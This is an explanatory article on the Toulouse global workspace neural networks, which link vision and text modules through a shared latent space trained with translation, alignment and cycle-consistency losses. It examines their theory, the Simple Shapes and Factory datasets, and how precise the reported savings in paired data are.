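# The Toulouse global workspace models for learning from few image–text pairs

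## The problem of scarce image–text pairs and the theory the models borrow

The Toulouse global workspace models are neural networks that join a vision network and a language network through one small shared representation. Their design comes from global workspace theory, an account of how specialised parts of the brain share information. Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen built the first of them at CerCo, a brain and cognition laboratory in Toulouse. Their 2023 paper, *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, reported that the model needed four to seven times fewer matched examples to learn to translate between images and descriptions than a comparable network trained only on matched examples. The shared representation also helped with later tasks, such as classifying shapes and finding a photograph's caption.

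### Learning from matched pairs

A vision–language model relates two modalities, or kinds of input: images and text. When the Toulouse work began, networks usually learned this relation from a very large number of pairs, each an image with text describing it. For the best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used 400 million pairs from the internet, as they report in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They had to assemble the collection themselves because the public datasets were too small. Two carefully labelled ones held about 100,000 training photos each, and a third, of 100 million photos, shrank to 15 million once they kept only images with an English title or description.

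CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each is a network that turns its input into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector. Each training step computes the similarity between every image vector and every text vector in a batch of 32,768 image–text pairs, about a billion combinations in all. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of all the others. Radford and colleagues had first tried a network that writes out the caption word by word. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard photo benchmark, three times more slowly than a simple model that predicts the caption's words in no particular order. Replacing word prediction in the simple model with matching images to texts made learning another four times more efficient.

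Later systems used even more data. Devillers and colleagues cite over 4 billion pairs for CoCa, a Google model that writes captions, and for DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator. They call this brute force and argue that the brain learns from less data. They add that the extra data does not always help, since some networks trained on several modalities do no better than networks trained on one. In *Deep Learning & the Global Workspace Theory*, a set of slides from October 2024, VanRullen guessed that a child gets far fewer than a million examples of explicit teaching.

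That comparison is loose, because the guess leaves out the years in which a child also hears people talk about things the child is looking at. CLIP had to learn to process images and text from its pairs, as well as to match them, because Radford and colleagues trained both encoders from scratch. A system that starts from a trained vision network needs pairs only to connect vision with language. There is a stronger practical case for using fewer pairs. Captioned photographs are plentiful online, but other kinds of matched data are not. Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024) point to robotics as a field where pairs are hard to obtain in *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*.

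### Alignment and translation

CLIP learns by alignment, which means it is trained to give matched inputs from two modalities the same latent vector and unmatched inputs different ones. This produces a shared space in which one can compare a photograph directly with a sentence, which is enough for image search. But alignment trains only the encoders, and CLIP has no decoder to turn a latent vector back into an image or a sentence. The objective also gives an encoder no reason to keep details that the other modality lacks. If captions never mention the grain of a wooden table, the image encoder can drop the grain without penalty. Devillers and colleagues cite earlier work from their own laboratory in which models of this kind tended to filter out such information and, as a result, generalised less well on purely visual tasks.

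Translation is a different objective, in which a model learns to produce a description from an image or an image from a description. Captioning networks and image generators learn this way. A translator needs both an encoder and a decoder, but it doesn't need a shared space. Image-to-text and text-to-image translation may use different intermediate vectors, and the objective doesn't require the vector for a picture of a red triangle to resemble the vector for the words "red triangle". There is then little reason to expect a classifier trained on one set of vectors to work on the other.

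A model can be trained on translation and alignment together, and Devillers and colleagues cite CoCa as evidence that the combination performs better. But it still needs matched pairs, because the trainer must know the right answer to score a translation and which text belongs to which image to score an alignment. The Toulouse group therefore added two objectives that need no pairs. Its reason for combining all four in one architecture came from outside machine learning.

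### Global workspace theory

The term "global workspace" began in artificial intelligence. According to the review *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, it meant a short-lived memory that let many specialised programs solve a problem together, an architecture that goes back to the research groups of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars turned the idea into a theory of consciousness. He wanted to explain how a nervous system that is mostly unconscious and does an enormous number of things in parallel gives rise to a conscious experience that is narrow and proceeds one thing at a time.

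Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialist modules, each handling one kind of work, such as vision, hearing, memory or movement, independently of the rest. The modules share a space of small, fixed capacity called the global workspace. Because they cannot all use it at once, they compete for access, and attention selects the winners according to how striking an input is and what the person is trying to do. The winning modules write their information into the workspace, which then broadcasts it to every module. According to the theory, conscious experience consists of this broadcast. Baars compared the system to a theatre in which the modules are both the actors and the audience.

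In a well-known experiment, which *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses as an illustration, people watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Viewers absorbed in counting can miss things in plain sight. Global workspace theory explains this by competition for access to the workspace. The instruction to count favours the passes, and information that loses the competition never reaches the workspace, however well the visual system has processed it.

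Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed a biological version of the theory, the global neuronal workspace, in 1998. The review *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* describes the broadcast as travelling along neurons with long fibres, which are dense in the prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate regions of the cortex. The characteristic sign of this broadcast in brain recordings is "ignition", in which the network either switches on as a whole or stays off.

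The evidence for the biological version is mixed. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested it against a rival theory on 256 people, after supporters of both had agreed on the predictions. Participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy using recordings from inside the prefrontal cortex, compared with more than 95% using recordings from the back of the brain. They mostly could not tell from prefrontal activity which way a face was pointing, although participants plainly saw it. The theory also predicts a second ignition when the picture disappears, which the researchers generally did not find. Some of the rival theory's predictions also failed.

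These results bear on where and when the brain broadcasts. Ferrante and colleagues themselves remark that theorists could revise the biology and keep the computational core, which is very hard to test directly in a brain. Because of this difficulty, VanRullen proposed in *Tester nos théories cognitives avec l’Intelligence Artificielle (IA) moderne*, an overview for French neuroscientists, to build a network with the architecture that the theory describes and see whether it gains abilities that other networks lack. Success would be evidence that the architecture is useful, but it would not show whether brains use it.

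### A workspace made of translators

VanRullen and Kanai (2020) set out the plan for such a network in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, an opinion article that *Trends in Neurosciences* published in 2021. VanRullen and Ryota Kanai, of the Tokyo company Araya, argued that deep learning had already produced capable networks for vision, speech, text, motor control and much else, and that any of them could serve as a specialist module.

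These networks can be connected because each has a latent space, the space of all its possible latent vectors. An autoencoder, for example, forms a latent space using two halves, an encoder that compresses an input into a latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that vector. The correct output is the input itself, so an autoencoder for images can learn from images alone. The one in the first Toulouse experiments compresses a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture from 3,072 numbers to 12. With so few numbers, the encoder has to capture what varies from picture to picture, and similar inputs tend to end up near each other in the latent space. Directions in the space can also acquire meaning. VanRullen and Kanai reproduce an example in which adding a fixed "smile" vector to a face's latent vector, then decoding the result, makes the face smile.

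Once such a module has learned its modality, its builders can freeze its weights to preserve what it has learned. Later training adjusts only the much smaller networks that link the module to the workspace.

VanRullen and Kanai proposed placing another latent space, the "global latent workspace", between the modules and training networks to translate between it and each module. They expected it to need about as many dimensions as a single module's latent space, or somewhat more, but far fewer than all the modules' spaces together. Because the workspace can't hold everything at once, they suggested using the attention mechanism of modern language models to select what enters. The workspace produces a query that depends on the current task, each module has a key, and a module gains access when its key matches the query. Very striking inputs would carry a "master key" that matches any query.

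The workspace can then broadcast information by translating it into each module's format. Suppose the vision module recognises a tiger. The workspace converts the vector for that sight into the vector that a language module uses for the word "tiger", and into the vector that a movement module uses for a plan to run away. Every module has the information available, but only those connected to the workspace at that moment act on it. VanRullen and Kanai expected that words would gain meaning from their links to sights and actions, and that the system could combine modules for tasks that none of them can do alone. They took no firm position on whether the system would be conscious, since the answer depends on which measure of consciousness one accepts.

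The plan requires training the translators, but matched data do not exist for many combinations of modules. VanRullen and Kanai give the example of a smell and the state of a video game. They took their solution from research on translating between human languages.

### Translation without matched sentences

Machine translation faced a similar shortage of pairs. Good systems needed millions of sentences matched with their translations, which don't exist for most languages, while text in a single language is easy to find. In 2015 Rico Sennrich and colleagues introduced a remedy they named back-translation. Suppose researchers want to translate English into French, and have a few matched sentences and a lot of French text without translations. They first train a system on the matched sentences to translate French into English. They then use it to translate the remaining French into rough English,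 and train the English-to-French system on the resulting pairs. Although the English in these pairs contains errors, the system still learns to produce French from real French sentences.

Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, trained a translation network without any matched sentences. The network encodes both languages into one latent space. It starts from a crude word-by-word dictionary, also learned without matched text, and then learns to restore a sentence from a scrambled copy in the same language and to recover a sentence from its own imperfect translation, a task called back-translation. A second network learns to predict the language from a latent vector, and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail, which pushes the two languages into the same region of the space. As the translations improve, they become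 better training data for back-translation. On one standard English–French test, the network did as well as a conventional system trained on 100,000 matched sentences. *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2018), by Lample, Ott and colleagues, explains that back-translation works because it turns a problem without right answers into a supervised one with noisy inputs.

Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues independently reached a similar result in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017). They also tested a mixed case, the closest to the Toulouse setting, by adding 100,000 matched sentences to the unmatched text. This system beat a comparable one trained on the full matched collection in all but one comparison. They suspected that the unmatched text helped partly because it was news, like the test sentences, so the gain may not carry over to other material.

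VanRullen and Kanai attribute the success to similarities in the shapes of different languages' latent spaces. Speakers of all languages talk about the same world, so in any language's latent space the word for "cat" should be close to the word for "dog" and far from the word for "machine". A model can therefore learn to align two languages by matching the shapes of their spaces. Applying this method to images and text requires the further assumption that image and sentence spaces also have similar shapes. VanRullen and Kanai did not rely on this assumption alone, and recommended adding matched examples wherever some exist.

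The general principle, cycle-consistency, is that translating an input into the other modality and back returns the input. It is older than its use in language. Devillers and colleagues trace it to a 2010 method that tracks a point forwards through a video, then backwards, and compares the two paths. In 2017 CycleGAN applied it to pictures, turning horses into zebras without matched photographs of the two. According to the group, researchers had typically used the principle for translation or for alignment, rarely for both, and never with a global workspace.

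### From the proposal to the models

VanRullen and Kanai posted their proposal in 2020, and it appeared in print in September 2021. Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen described the first working model in a June 2023 preprint, which *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* published online in 2024 and in print in 2025. The model connects only two modules, so they left out the attention mechanism.

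Funding came from a research chair at ANITI, the Toulouse institute for artificial and natural intelligence, and an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council. The grant supports VanRullen's project GLoW, which runs from 2023 to 2028. The project's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's project register, is titled *AI-based architecture for robust and flexible cognition* and lists its aims as building the workspace into increasingly complex deep learning models and comparing them with brain networks. A second ANITI chair, for 2024 to 2028, extends the work to robots.

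Four extensions have followed. In 2024, Maytié, Devillers and colleagues applied the workspace to reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error. *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen) and *Multimodal Dreaming* (Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen) appeared in 2025. *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues) appeared in 2026.

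## How the workspace is defined and trained

### From a picture to a description

Devillers and colleagues made Simple Shapes, a dataset of computer-drawn shapes, for their main experiments. The vision module compresses each picture, such as one of a tiny yellow triangle, to a latent vector of 12 numbers. This module is an autoencoder that the group trained on images alone and then froze. A small four-layer network, the image encoder, converts the latent vector into the picture's workspace vector, which also has 12 numbers. A second network of the same size, the text decoder, converts the workspace vector into 12 numbers in the format of the text module's latent space.

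The text module defines what those last numbers mean. It runs an English sentence through BERT, a Google language model that represents the sentence as 768 numbers, and compresses these to 12. It can also rebuild the 768 numbers from the 12, and small networks attached to it predict the shape, size, position, colour and orientation that the sentence describes. If the workspace has translated the picture correctly, these networks will predict a tiny yellow triangle. Other experiments replace the English sentence with an attribute vector, which describes the scene exactly in 11 numbers: three for shape, two for position, one for size, three for colour, and two for the sine and cosine of the angle.

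The group trains four small networks, an encoder and a decoder for each modality. In the 2024 reinforcement-learning study by Maytié and colleagues, each Simple Shapes encoder has about 35,000 weights, compared with nearly six million in the vision module. The public code from bdvllrs, *Bim GW*, has separate scripts for training the modules, saving their latent vectors for the whole dataset, and training the workspace.

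The workspace consists of the 12 numbers that both encoders produce and both decoders accept, and it has no weights of its own. Only training can make the two encoders use these numbers in the same way. The architecture alone would allow the third number, for example, to track colour for pictures and position for sentences.

### Four properties

Devillers and colleagues define four properties that the trained model should have. Let x be the latent vector of an image and y the latent vector of the text that describes it. The encoders eᵥ (vision) and eₜ (text) map these vectors into the workspace, and the decoders dᵥ and dₜ map workspace vectors back to the vision and text latent spaces.

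| Property | Starting from an image | Starting from a text | Needs pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | dₜ(eᵥ(x)) = y | dᵥ(eₜ(y)) = x | Yes |
| Alignment | eᵥ(x) = eₜ(y) if x and y match, and eᵥ(x) ≠ eₜ(y) if they don't | The same condition | Yes |
| Demi-cycle consistency | dᵥ(eᵥ(x)) = x | dₜ(eₜ(y)) = y | No |
| Cycle-consistency | dᵥ(eₜ(dₜ(eᵥ(x)))) = x | dₜ(eᵥ(dᵥ(eₜ(y)))) = y | No |

Translation and alignment involve both x and its partner y, whereas the two cycle properties compare an input only with its own reconstruction. A demi-cycle takes an image into the workspace and back out as an image, while a full cycle converts it to the text format before turning it back into an image. Every image and text can therefore contribute to training, with or without a partner. Semi-supervised training combines the two kinds of objective, using a few paired examples and many unpaired ones.

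All four equations can hold exactly only if each image has one description and each description fits one image. Attribute vectors meet this condition, but English text doesn't, because two slightly different images can share a sentence, and no decoder could recover both from it. With English text, a model can therefore satisfy the four equations only approximately.

### The losses

Each property has a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from satisfying it. For translation and the two cycle properties, the loss is the squared difference between the vector the model produces and the correct one, averaged over examples and both directions. For attribute vectors, Devillers and colleagues score the shape category separately, with the standard classification loss.

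The alignment loss uses the cosine of the angle between two workspace vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the formula Devillers and colleagues print, a matched pair with cosine c contributes −log(c) and an unmatched pair contributes −log(1 − c). This treats the cosine as a probability, but the formula can't work as written because a cosine can be negative and a negative number has no real logarithm.

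The formula probably describes only loosely what the group computed. Elsewhere in the same paper, Devillers and colleagues call their loss similar to CLIP's, and Maytié and colleagues say in the 2024 study that they use CLIP's. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues call it InfoNCE, a name for losses of this type, and say they left it unchanged from the original model. CLIP's loss converts the similarities between each image and all the texts in a batch into probabilities, and penalises a low probability for the text paired with that image. It does the same for each text against all the images.

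This loss can be small even when the two vectors differ, because the true partner only has to be clearly more similar than the alternatives, and cosine similarity ignores the vectors' lengths. A decoder can therefore produce different outputs from two workspace vectors that point in the same direction and so count as perfectly aligned.

The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = w₁·L(translation) + w₂·L(alignment) + w₃·L(cycle) + w₄·L(demi-cycle)

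In the Simple Shapes experiments, Devillers and colleagues fixed w₁ at 1 and chose each of the other weights from 0.1, 1 and 10 to get the best translation and alignment. They concluded that a low weight for alignment and a weight of 1 for everything else suit most of their experiments. Maytié and colleagues gave the two cycle terms more weight when pairs were scarce. On Simple Shapes, they used a weight of 5 with fully paired data and 10 when only one example in a hundred was paired.

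Each training batch contains about as many paired as unpaired examples, however few pairs exist, so pairs from a small set are repeated more often. The group built its comparison models by setting the weights of some objectives to zero, which removes those objectives without changing the networks. The full workspace model trains on all four objectives, and the contrastive-only model trains on alignment alone.

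### How the properties depend on one another

For a matched image and text, some of the properties follow from others. Devillers and colleagues state four such relations, and each takes one line to derive:

- **Translation gives cycle-consistency.** dᵥ(eₜ(dₜ(eᵥ(x)))) = dᵥ(eₜ(y)) = x.
- **Translation and alignment give demi-cycle consistency.** dᵥ(eᵥ(x)) = dᵥ(eₜ(y)) = x.
- **Translation and demi-cycle consistency give alignment, if either decoder is injective.** dₜ(eᵥ(x)) = y = dₜ(eₜ(y)), so eᵥ(x) = eₜ(y).
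- **Alignment and demi-cycle consistency give translation.** dₜ(eᵥ(x)) = dₜ(eₜ(y)) = y.

A decoder is injective if it never turns two different workspace vectors into the same output. If the text decoder is not injective, an image and its description could have different workspace vectors and still decode to the same text. The training does not enforce injectivity.

Devillers and colleagues checked the relation by training a model on translation and demi-cycles only. Its encoders were better aligned than those of a model trained on translation alone, but less well aligned than those of models trained with an alignment loss. The researchers suggest that the model generalised imperfectly to new data, or that its encoders were not strictly injective. But the proof requires an injective decoder, so the mention of encoders looks like a slip.

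Because of these relations, the group expected unpaired data to improve translation and alignment. Suppose a model has learned from a few thousand pairs to place most pictures close to their descriptions in the workspace. Demi-cycles on hundreds of thousands of unpaired texts then train the text decoder to recover a text from its workspace vector. If a picture's vector is close to its description's vector, the same decoder should also produce the right description from the picture.

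The argument is weaker for full cycles. Cycle-consistency follows from good translation, but none of the four relations uses it as a premise, so they don't show that training on it improves anything else. Its value has to come from ruling out bad translators. For example, a translator that drops the triangle's colour can't restore it on the way back, so the cycle loss penalises it even if no one knows the correct description. Full cycles also train all four networks together on unpaired data, whereas a demi-cycle stays within one modality. Experiments have to determine how much this helps, and Devillers and colleagues present the benefit of combining all four objectives as a hypothesis.

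### Why some pairs are indispensable

The cycle losses can't determine which translation is correct. Devillers and colleagues illustrate this by matching the letters {a, b, c} to the numbers {1, 2, 3}. Each of the six one-to-one matchings, followed by its inverse, returns every letter to itself, so all six have zero cycle error. Knowing that a goes with 1 leaves two possible matchings, and also knowing that c goes with 3 leaves only one.

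The example shows that pairs are necessary, but it gives little reason to think that a few are enough, since it takes two pairs out of three to determine the matching. For 500,000 unrelated items, the same reasoning would require 499,999 pairs. The model can work with far fewer because its inputs are related, and neural networks of this kind give similar outputs for similar inputs. One example of a tiny yellow triangle therefore also constrains the translation of slightly larger and greener ones.

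Smoothness doesn't remove every ambiguity. A model could consistently swap left and right, describing a triangle on the left as being on the right, then drawing it on the left when it turns that description back into a picture. The cycle error would be zero. The demi-cycle error could be zero too, if the text encoder makes the swap on the way into the workspace and the text decoder undoes it on the way out. The dataset's statistics wouldn't reveal the swap either, because Simple Shapes places its shapes uniformly across the frame, so "left" is as common as "right". A single paired example with the shape well to one side of the centre would expose the error.

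Natural images are less symmetrical than Simple Shapes, so Devillers and colleagues suggest that the richness of real data might make it easier to align modalities from unpaired examples. This is plausible, since a model that swapped up and down would have to put the sky below the ground. However, English captions correspond to photographs much more loosely than attribute vectors do to drawn shapes.

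### What counts as a workspace

Devillers and colleagues say that a network with two modalities includes a global workspace if it satisfies alignment and at least one of the other three properties. Alignment makes the representation shared, so that an input has the same vector whichever modality it arrives in. The additional property trains the decoders that the model needs for broadcast, which here means decoding a workspace vector back into the modules' own latent spaces.

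The contrastive-only model fails this test because its loss depends only on the encoders. Its decoders would keep their initial random weights, so the modules could not use their output. CLIP also fails because it has no decoders. A model trained only on translation has working decoders, but nothing makes the two directions of translation share a space.

The criterion is slightly too loose. Suppose the two encoders agree perfectly, but both decoders swap left and right. Given an image of a triangle on the left, the text decoder writes "on the right". The text encoder maps this text to the workspace vector for a triangle on the right, and the image decoder then draws a triangle on the left. The network satisfies alignment and cycle-consistency, so it counts as having a workspace, although everything it broadcasts is wrong. Combining alignment with demi-cycles or translation rules this out.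 The group's main models all train on translation, so they also avoid the problem.

A larger question is how much of global workspace theory the criterion captures. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) lists four indicators that a system has the kind of workspace the theory describes:

- specialised modules that can work in parallel
- a workspace of limited capacity, with selective attention controlling what enters
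- broadcast to all modules
- attention that depends on the system's current state, so that the workspace can call on modules one after another to carry out a complex task

The first Toulouse model has the modules, and the broadcast for two of them, but neither form of attention. The experimenter chooses one modality at a time to write to the workspace, so the modules never compete.

The workspace also lacks the kind of limited capacity that, according to *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, makes selective attention necessary. In Simple Shapes, the workspace has 12 numbers, as does each latent vector from the image and text modules. This is within the range that VanRullen and Kanai proposed. But the two inputs never enter together, so they don't compete for space. Capacity matters more in the 2026 version by Bertin-Johannet and colleagues,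 where modalities can enter together. Its Simple Shapes workspace has 32 numbers for inputs of 8, 10 and 64, and an attention mechanism weights the modalities.

The model also lacks recurrence, the feedback that would let information circulate and persist. VanRullen and Kanai suggested that broadcast information would return from the modules' formats to the shared space and keep reverberating, and that this might correspond to ignition in the brain. In the 2023 model, a vector passes through an encoder and a decoder once. A full cycle makes a second pass, but the workspace keeps no state from one input to the next. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues still list dynamic processing as future work.

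Devillers and colleagues call their workspace "implicit" because the shared space exists only if the training losses produce it. With different loss weights, the same architecture yields two unrelated spaces. In *Multimodal Dreaming*, Maytié and colleagues note that the original model kept a separate representation for each modality, and they merge the two into one vector.

Devillers and colleagues say that they took up some of the main features of global workspace theory and left the others for later, and that their findings "do not prove or disprove" the theory. That is a fair description of the model, and it limits what the word "workspace" can imply. VanRullen and Kanai left open how many modules a system needs before its shared space becomes a global workspace.

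A small network might be enough to meet all of global workspace theory's functional criteria for consciousness. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), by Larissa Albantakis, describes one that does, made of two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace. We can therefore infer little about what a network does with the required components from the fact that it has them.

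### What a causal test would require

He and Wu (2026) propose a way to test whether a module that receives a message combines it with its own knowledge or only passes on an answer that another module worked out. Their paper, *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, lists the models of Devillers and colleagues and of Maytié and colleagues among those that researchers have evaluated only by measuring performance and removing parts. Such tests can show that a workspace helps, but they can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

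He and Wu separate these possibilities by transplanting a message from one input to another. In their example, one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. In the first story, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill is in the kitchen with the football. They run the network on the first story, replace the first module's message with the one it sent during the second, and ask where the football is. The answer is "room" if the receiving module ignores the message, "kitchen" if the message already contains the answer, and "hospital" if the message contains only the fact that Bill has the football and the receiving module looks up Bill in its own memory of the first story.

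This transplant is the second of four tests. The researchers first switch the workspace off to see whether the network depends on it. After the transplant, they intervene on the receiver's memory lookups to see how the message takes effect, and then check whether several receivers can use the same message.

He and Wu built four small language models with separate memories and a shared workspace. In these models, the transplant produced the combined answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. Two other models, which differed only in their training data, had almost identical accuracy, and both failed without the workspace. The transplant showed that one was passing on finished answers while the other was combining information. A further design had a built-in broadcast but hardly used it. With the broadcast set to zero, its two trained models still answered 2,017 of 2,048 questions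 correctly, because a single module could read all the facts.

The first Toulouse model would pass the dependence test automatically, since its decoders have no input except the workspace. Researchers would learn little more from a transplant. If they gave the text decoder the workspace vector of a different picture, it should describe that picture, but the text module has no information of its own about the scene to combine with that vector. The network can pass on content, but its design does not allow the kind of use that He and Wu are looking for.

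A proper test would need a receiving module with its own knowledge and a task that requires both that knowledge and the incoming message. For example, the text module could hold a list that assigns each shape to a numbered bin, while only the vision module sees the shape, and the task would be to name the shape's bin. Researchers could then replace the message with one from a trial with a different shape and a different list, and check whether the answer is the original trial's bin, the other trial's bin, or the bin that the original list assigns to the new shape.

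Two other studies suggest further interventions. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes an experiment that reduces a workspace's capacity and checks whether broadcast, ignition and task accuracy decline together. The equivalent for the Toulouse models would be to retrain them with a workspace of fewer than 12 numbers, although a network without recurrence has no ignition to measure. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang alter concepts inside vision–language models and find that the changes can redirect answers to questions that take several steps of reasoning. They also find that concepts become readable early in training, but that the models only later learn to reliably select the concepts a question calls for. So if a classifier can read a triangle's shape from the workspace, the information is there, but other modules may not use it.

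## Simple Shapes and the number of pairs that cycle-consistency saves

To measure how many pairs the cycle losses save, researchers need data in which every image has a known description, so they can hide as many of the matches as they like and still check the results. Devillers and colleagues wrote a program that can generate any number of such examples. It makes each image and its description from the same list of attributes, so the two have the same content. The images are simple enough for small networks, which let the group train many models under different conditions.

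### Simple Shapes

Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and shows one coloured shape on a black background. The shape is an egg, an isosceles triangle or a diamond, chosen because each has an unambiguous orientation. The program picks the size, position, rotation and colour at random, with a minimum lightness that keeps the shape visible. The attribute vector records these values on a scale from −1 to 1. It gives the rotation as a sine and a cosine because an angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0 at a full turn, which would give some nearly correct answers a large error.

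Before writing the rules for the program that generates the English sentences, the group asked people to describe sample images accurately enough for someone else to reproduce them. The program imitates the 100 descriptions collected. A diamond, for example, can be a "kite" or an "arrow-shaped polygon". The program rounds size to one of four words, position to a cell in a seven-by-seven grid and colour to the nearest of 141 named colours. It gives rotation as one of 16 compass points, as a corner or side of the image, or in degrees. It also varies the order of the attributes, the linking words and the synonyms, making 39 choices in all for each sentence.

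Even with this rounding, descriptions that give rotation as compass points can distinguish up to 1.3 million combinations of attributes, so 5,000 pairs cover less than 0.4% of them. A model that translates well after training on 5,000 pairs must have learned how the attributes vary, since it can't have memorised the combinations.

The public release, *Simple Shapes Dataset* (2023), has 500,000 training samples and 1,000 each for validation and testing. It includes the vision module's latent vectors and BERT's output for each sentence, so users can train a workspace without running either network. The code from bdvllrs includes the generating program and the weights of both modules. *Model checkpoints of GW for the simple shapes dataset* (2024) adds trained workspace weights for a later version of the code. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues used a version with a million training samples, 50,000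 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

### Factory

The group built a second dataset, Factory, to test the method on more realistic images. It has 200,000 images of 128 by 128 pixels from a robot simulator. They all show the same factory floor from the same viewpoint, with a robot, crates, barrels and a conveyor belt in fixed places. Only a table varies in position, orientation and hue. The attribute vector has six numbers, two for each of these properties. The English sentences sometimes locate the table by its surroundings, for example "near oil barrels".

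Factory images look more like photographs than Simple Shapes images do, but fewer properties vary between scenes. Factory therefore tests whether the method can handle cluttered images more than whether it can handle varied content.

### What the modules learned before the experiment

The vision module is a variational autoencoder, trained without labels to reconstruct images while keeping its latent vectors close to a standard bell-curve distribution. The group expected this constraint to make the latent space more regular and translation easier.

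On Factory, an ordinary autoencoder reproduced the large fixed background at the expense of the table. The group therefore added a trainable image that the module subtracts from each input and adds back to its output. During training this image came to hold the background, leaving the autoencoder to represent the table.

The group gave the text module more supervision. While the module learned to compress BERT's output, it also had to predict the attributes and the program's 39 choices from the compressed vector. These predictions had a weight of 1,000,000 in the total loss, compared with 1 for the usual autoencoder terms. For Factory, the predictions had a weight of 100,000.

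The attribute labels used to train the text module are the same values the program used to draw the pictures. The module's latent space was therefore already organised around what the pictures show before the experiment began. Devillers and colleagues could fairly describe the module as trained on one modality, since its training used no images, but the count of image–text pairs omits the supervision from these labels. Someone starting from ordinary captions would not have them. The experiments with attribute vectors avoid the problem because they use no text module, but they require an exact numerical description of every scene, which is rare outside simulations.

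### Varying the number of pairs

For Simple Shapes, the group kept between 50 and 500,000 of the matches between images and descriptions and hid the rest. It trained four main models at each of nine settings in this range until they stopped improving. Two models used only the matched pairs. One of them learned translation, and the other learned translation and alignment. The remaining two could also use all the images and descriptions without their matches. One learned translation and full cycles, and the other was the full workspace model. All the models at a given setting had the same pairs, and the group tested every model on the same 1,000 images and descriptions.

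The models with cycle losses reached a given translation error with far fewer pairs:

| Dataset | Description | Reported saving | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Shapes | Attribute vector | About 6-fold | 5,000 with cycle losses, about 30,000 without |
| Simple Shapes | English | 4.5-fold | Not stated |
| Factory | Attribute vector | About 7-fold | 200 with cycle losses, about 1,400 without |
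| Factory | English | 4.3-fold | Not stated |

The savings come from the cycle losses and don't require a shared workspace. The model trained on translation and full cycles has no alignment loss, yet it needed fewer pairs than the purely supervised models. The 4.3-fold figure for Factory compares this model with one trained on translation alone. Without an alignment or demi-cycle loss, though, images and their descriptions had unrelated workspace vectors, no matter how many pairs the model was trained on. On Factory, the cycle losses also reduced the number of pairs the full workspace model needed for alignment, though less for English than for attribute vectors.

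The group then fixed the number of pairs and varied the amount of unpaired data. With 5,000 pairs on Simple Shapes, the gains levelled off at about 50,000 unpaired samples, a tenth of the dataset. With 200 pairs on Factory, the models with cycle losses overtook the supervised ones somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 samples in total, and about 10,000 gave most of the benefit. The method needs about ten times as many unpaired samples as pairs on Simple Shapes and about 50 times as many on Factory, but far less data than was used to train CLIP.

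In slides from October 2024, Maytié reported the same effect of pair count on translation in a later model, whose workspace can take in several modalities at once. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues reused the four losses in 2026 but didn't repeat the comparison.

### How precise the savings are

All four comparisons favour the cycle losses, which is good evidence that the effect is real on data of this kind. Its size is less certain. The group trained no supervised model on 30,000 pairs, so that figure must have been read off the curve between the nearest settings, 10,000 and 50,000. Those two points alone place the saving between 2-fold and 10-fold. On Factory, the nearest settings to 1,400 pairs were 500 and 5,000, which place the saving between 2.5-fold and 25-fold. A smooth curve makes the reported values reasonable estimates, but they are not direct measurements.

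Devillers and colleagues ran each experiment with one random seed because they lacked the computing power for more. They concede that more runs would have let them estimate the variability, but they don't expect the general conclusions to change. Giving every model the same pairs makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on which pairs were used, which could matter a good deal when there are only 200.

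Choosing loss weights may also have helped the full workspace model. On Simple Shapes, the group could choose among 27 combinations of weights for it, while the model trained only on translation had no weights to adjust. Picking the best of many runs tends to improve the score a little even when the settings make no difference.

A more important advantage is that the unpaired images and descriptions came from the same scenes, because the group made the unpaired collections by hiding matches. Every unpaired image had its correct description somewhere in the text collection, but it matters more that shapes, colours and positions occurred equally often in both collections. When a model translates an image into a text vector during a cycle, the result is therefore likely to resemble descriptions the text networks trained on. This is less certain when photographs and text come from different sources,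 so the experiment probably shows the cycle losses under favourable conditions.

The project's progress report on CORDIS cites the same paper for "5 to 10 times less labelled data", a larger figure than the paper's own 4 to 7 times. The four reported comparisons support the paper's range.

### Photographs with human captions

For a more natural test, the group used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each. The vision module was ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the text module was BGE, a network that turns sentences into vectors. Neither is an autoencoder, so the group couldn't turn the workspace's output back into pictures. Instead, it measured retrieval, which is how well a model finds the right caption for a photograph, or the right photograph for a caption, among candidates from 1,000 test photographs.

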